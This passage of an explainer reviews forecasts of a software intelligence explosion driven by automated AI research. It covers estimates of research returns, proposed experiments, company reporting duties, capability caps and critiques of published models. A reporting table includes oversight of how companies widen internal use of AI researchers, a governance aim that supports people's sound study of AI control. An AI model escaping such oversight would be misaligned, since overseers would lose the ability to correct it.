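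*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics and would now learn more from experiments, several of which they propose.

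One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could retrain models with old and new algorithms on old and new data to separate the two effects, which they can't do by comparing published models. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely. A data-driven loop would still be possible, though, because AI can also filter data, check answers and build training environments.

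Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and record how much they discover. This would help estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from company accounts. Random assignment matters because in ordinary data the best-funded teams may also have the best researchers.

Companies may not want to ration chips at random, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest easier alternatives. Experimenters could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose they answer 1.2 times for researchers and 1.4 times for compute. If labour and compute substitute with an elasticity of one, doubling both should give the product, 1.68. A higher answer means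 that the two are complements and σ is below one. The answer for doubling both also gives an estimate of λ, since doubling every input multiplies the pace by 2^λ. However, managers would be guessing about conditions they have never seen.

Neither test measures f. To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much more research people get done with a more capable model. Comparing two successive models would suit their calibration better than comparing AI with no AI, because the loop depends on the gain from the next improvement. They also ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would improve estimates of software growth and so of r. Finally, they ask companies to report how many researchers and engineers they employ at each level of seniority.

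Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would hold them back less. If the algorithms don't, existing estimates of r are too high for a software-only loop. A convincing test has to include runs at the scale of the largest models, and only a handful of companies have enough chips for that.

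## What modellers and critics conclude from results near the threshold

People can draw different conclusions from the same estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues say these figures suggest radical acceleration after full automation if nothing else holds progress back, and they treat a chip shortage as a separate question on which the evidence is mixed. When Ho and Whitfill include a chip shortage in their calculations, all the estimates fall below one, and they conclude that the field needs better evidence.

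### Preparing without a settled estimate

In their safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind assume that automated research could plausibly set off accelerating progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches highly skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers rely mainly on Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r, which are below one for computer chess and above one for other software. They accept that this evidence is inconclusive but still conclude that "we should be prepared for this eventuality".

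Their other evidence is just as divided. The economist William Nordhaus expects economic growth to accelerate rapidly only in a century or more, while Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that AI will make growth about ten times faster by 2100. In surveys since 2016, most AI researchers have given at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. Their median probability of explosive growth within two years was only 20 per cent. These forecasts cover the whole economy or all technology, so they provide little evidence about software running on a fixed stock of chips.

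Developers have reason to prepare even while the value of r is unsettled. Shah and colleagues argue that developers must design protections against severe harm before they have clear evidence of the dangerous capabilities. They expect capabilities to improve fairly smoothly as compute and research effort grow, even if research effort grows explosively. Developers could then still test their safeguards at each step in capability, but the steps would come much faster. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI to do some of the safety work, and they favour safeguards that developers can add to today's training methods at short notice. Both measures would also help at r = 0.9, where a large automated workforce could still bring several years of rapid progress.

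The word "plausible" is the weak point, because it can mean a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance. Repeating it can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI that companies use internally, cites both Shah and colleagues and Eth and Davidson for the possibility of runaway progress. Both groups draw on Erdil and colleagues' estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper.

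How much the probability matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm in an explosion. It is worth taking if the chance of an explosion is above 5 per cent, so it would be justified under both the chess estimate, which gives a 13 per cent chance that r exceeds one, and the language-model estimate, which gives 97 per cent. If it costs 10 units, the chance must be above 50 per cent, and only the language-model estimate would justify it.

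### What companies would have to report

Chan and colleagues first ask policymakers to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies, which is one of the less demanding options.

| Purpose | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Judging how likely an explosion is | How far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold back progress; how research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
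| Noticing that one has begun | The share of research contributions that AI produces; the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency |
| Checking that people remain in control | How the company decides to widen its internal use of AI researchers; where they affect high-stakes research decisions and who oversees them; incidents |

The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, and Chan and colleagues also want public funding for independent measurement. They say current mandatory rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Some companies voluntarily publish figures, but coverage is uneven. Governments could go further and have independent evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place evaluators inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare this with American regulation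 of nuclear plants and banks. They think the strictest rules make most sense for companies with the strongest AI researchers.

Chan and colleagues' more burdensome proposals include conditions on continued development and limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Because of the uncertainty, they propose preparing these measures now and activating them as evidence emerges. That avoids imposing the full burden early, but someone still has to decide what evidence is enough, and Chan and colleagues leave open how to define the start of an explosion precisely.

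### Whether the model adds anything to the guesses

Ho and Whitfill criticise the model as well as the data. They share Trammell's objection that Jones's equation sets no limit on parallel research. They add that it counts researchers without considering their ability, although infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would arguably change little.

The critics say that the estimates, taken at face value, make an explosion quite plausible and at least hard to rule out, so they are not forecasting slow progress. They also doubt that the experiments they propose will settle the question. One reader replied that it would be better to study the barriers to automating real research tasks, such as AI's difficulty in learning from few examples or continuing to learn after training. Such studies would be more useful for predicting when full automation might arrive than for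 estimating r.

Another reader objected more sharply, in a comment on Davidson and Houlden's paper, that the forecast was much more elaborate than the knowledge behind it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning could make it 3 to 30 times more efficient. The reader asked why the figure could not be 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. People who read only the summary might mistake the equations and simulation for evidence.

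The main result supports this worry. Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year comes almost entirely from the range of initial speed-ups they assumed, which they based partly on the guesses of a handful of AI researchers.

Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. An earlier draft had more caveats, but reviewers had called them excessive, and he now thought he should have kept them. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecasts. But he defended the simulation on the grounds that it lets readers see what the assumptions imply and try their own.

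A third reader added up the separate gains that Davidson and Houlden had listed beyond human learning and got an upper limit of 14 orders of magnitude instead of the paper's 12. Davidson corrected the sum. The simulation had used a more cautious upper limit of 10, so he reran it with 16. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, and the chance of more than fifteen years of progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10 per cent.

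The rerun supports both modellers and critics. A stranger was able to find a mistake because the calculation was published, and the forecast of a moderate speed-up still held after it was corrected. However, the probability of the most extreme outcomes depends on a limit that nobody knows how to estimate. Without the model, a forecaster would still have to guess the limit, and readers could no longer see the guess.

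### Using the model to choose what to measure

Tadepalli accepts that his model cannot give a trustworthy probability. He calls his analysis considerably more speculative than is standard in economics and his data weak and somewhat cobbled together. He still thinks the model is useful because it identifies the rate of efficiency progress as the most valuable thing to measure.

His more robust result is that efficiency, rather than capability, is likely to hold progress back. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of his draws. Both returns are divided by the growth rate of research labour, so the dispute over who counts as a researcher, which can change r fourfold, does not affect which return is lower.

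The ranking of measurements is less robust, because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. His range for growth in research labour is 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year, which excludes the figure of 0.21 for research and engineering staff across the whole sector. Extending it to 0.21 would give labour growth a spread of 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.40 for efficiency progress. Establishing who counts as a researcher might then be more useful than measuring the rate of efficiency progress.

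The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so its ranking doesn't include them. Ho and Whitfill's correction for those chips divides r by three, a bigger change than most errors in measuring efficiency would cause. A finding that efficiency matters most therefore means only that it matters most among Tadepalli's six inputs.

Even a perfect measurement of efficiency progress would give r only if efficiency and research labour had both grown steadily. Cunningham and colleagues list the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists still need to measure, and Tadepalli also asks for data on how efficiency responds to research effort. Chan and colleagues' reports could supply some of that data. Chan and colleagues list efficiency gains as a sign that an explosion has begun, but in Tadepalli's model the data would be most useful before an explosion begins.

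### A cap on efficiency returns

Tadepalli suggests slowing efficiency progress, which would mean a government capping the efficiency return at one. At his central estimate of 1.07, that requires a cut of about 6 per cent. Limiting capability instead would not affect long-run acceleration until the capability return had fallen by more than two-thirds, from 3.45 to 1.07.

His 95 per cent interval for the efficiency return, 0.45 to 2.52, shows how little the figure of 6 per cent can guarantee.

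| True efficiency return | Cut needed to bring it to one | Return after a 6% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | none | 0.42 |
| 1.07 | about 6% | about 1 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.41 |
| 2.52 | 60% | 2.37 |

At the bottom of the interval, the policy would impose costs to prevent an explosion that could not happen. At the top, a 6 per cent cut would have little effect, delaying the asymptote by about a tenth if β is one and the initial growth rate is unchanged.

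Tadepalli proposes capping the return itself, so that the size of the cut would adjust to the true value, which he says depends on how fast efficiency is really growing. But a regulator would have to know the return to enforce the cap. Over his range for labour growth, the shortest halving time allowed for the compute needed to run a fixed task varies from about 7 to 13 months. If the regulator allowed 7 months when the correct limit was 13, the return could be as high as 1.8.

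The cap would also have to reduce how much efficiency each unit of research produces. If a company only assigned a smaller share of its researchers to the problem, progress would start more slowly, but r would stay the same and the loop could still accelerate. Tadepalli counts better work from the same compute as an efficiency gain, so the cap would have to cover improvements in an AI system's research judgement as well as reductions in the compute needed to run it.

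A successful cap at exactly one would keep progress at whatever speed it had reached. If full automation had already made progress five times faster, it would stay that fast. The cap could also be too high if AI did part of the research on chips, since that feedback lowers the threshold for software below one.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capability can increase within a given period. Because the limit applies to the speed of progress, a regulator could enforce it without knowing r, and it would also cover a loop that starts very fast with r below one. The regulator would still need a reliable measure of capability, and the limit could delay useful progress even if no explosion was coming.

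### What a forecast should state

Forecasters use "explosion" for different events. Tadepalli counts a draw as an explosion if growth eventually keeps accelerating, even if the acceleration is too slow to notice for decades. Chan and colleagues use it to mean AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent includes runs in which r is below one but the initial speed-up is large, so their figure and Tadepalli's 49 per cent of draws measure different things.

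A forecast is easier to interpret if it gives the chance of a particular speed-up within a particular period, and says whether the speed-up is in software or in AI progress as a whole and when the period starts. In Davidson and Houlden's accounting, six times the recent pace of software progress is only three times the recent pace overall. Their 60 per cent applies only once AI has taken over all AI research, so someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of that happening by 2030 should put the chance that it happens by then and leads to the speed-up at 30 per cent.

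A forecast should give the whole distribution of r, including its median and range, because a median of 1.07 means something different with a spread of 0.1 than with a spread of 0.44. It should also say whether r already accounts for scarce chips.

The other bottlenecks need the same treatment: how easily AI researchers can replace experiments, how short a training run can become, how far software can improve, and whether the stock of chips grows. When the evidence on one conflicts, a forecaster can give a separate probability for each case. Suppose the chance of a given speed-up is 60 per cent if AI researchers can replace experiments and 10 per cent if they can't. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely would estimate 35 per cent overall, and a reader who thinks replacement unlikely could work out a lower figure.

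Stating a speed-up and a date also lets people check the forecast later. Cunningham and colleagues would like new ways to draw people into prediction markets on AI progress. Such a market could settle bets on whether the compute needed for a fixed task fell eightfold within a year, but not on whether progress would have gone on accelerating for ever.
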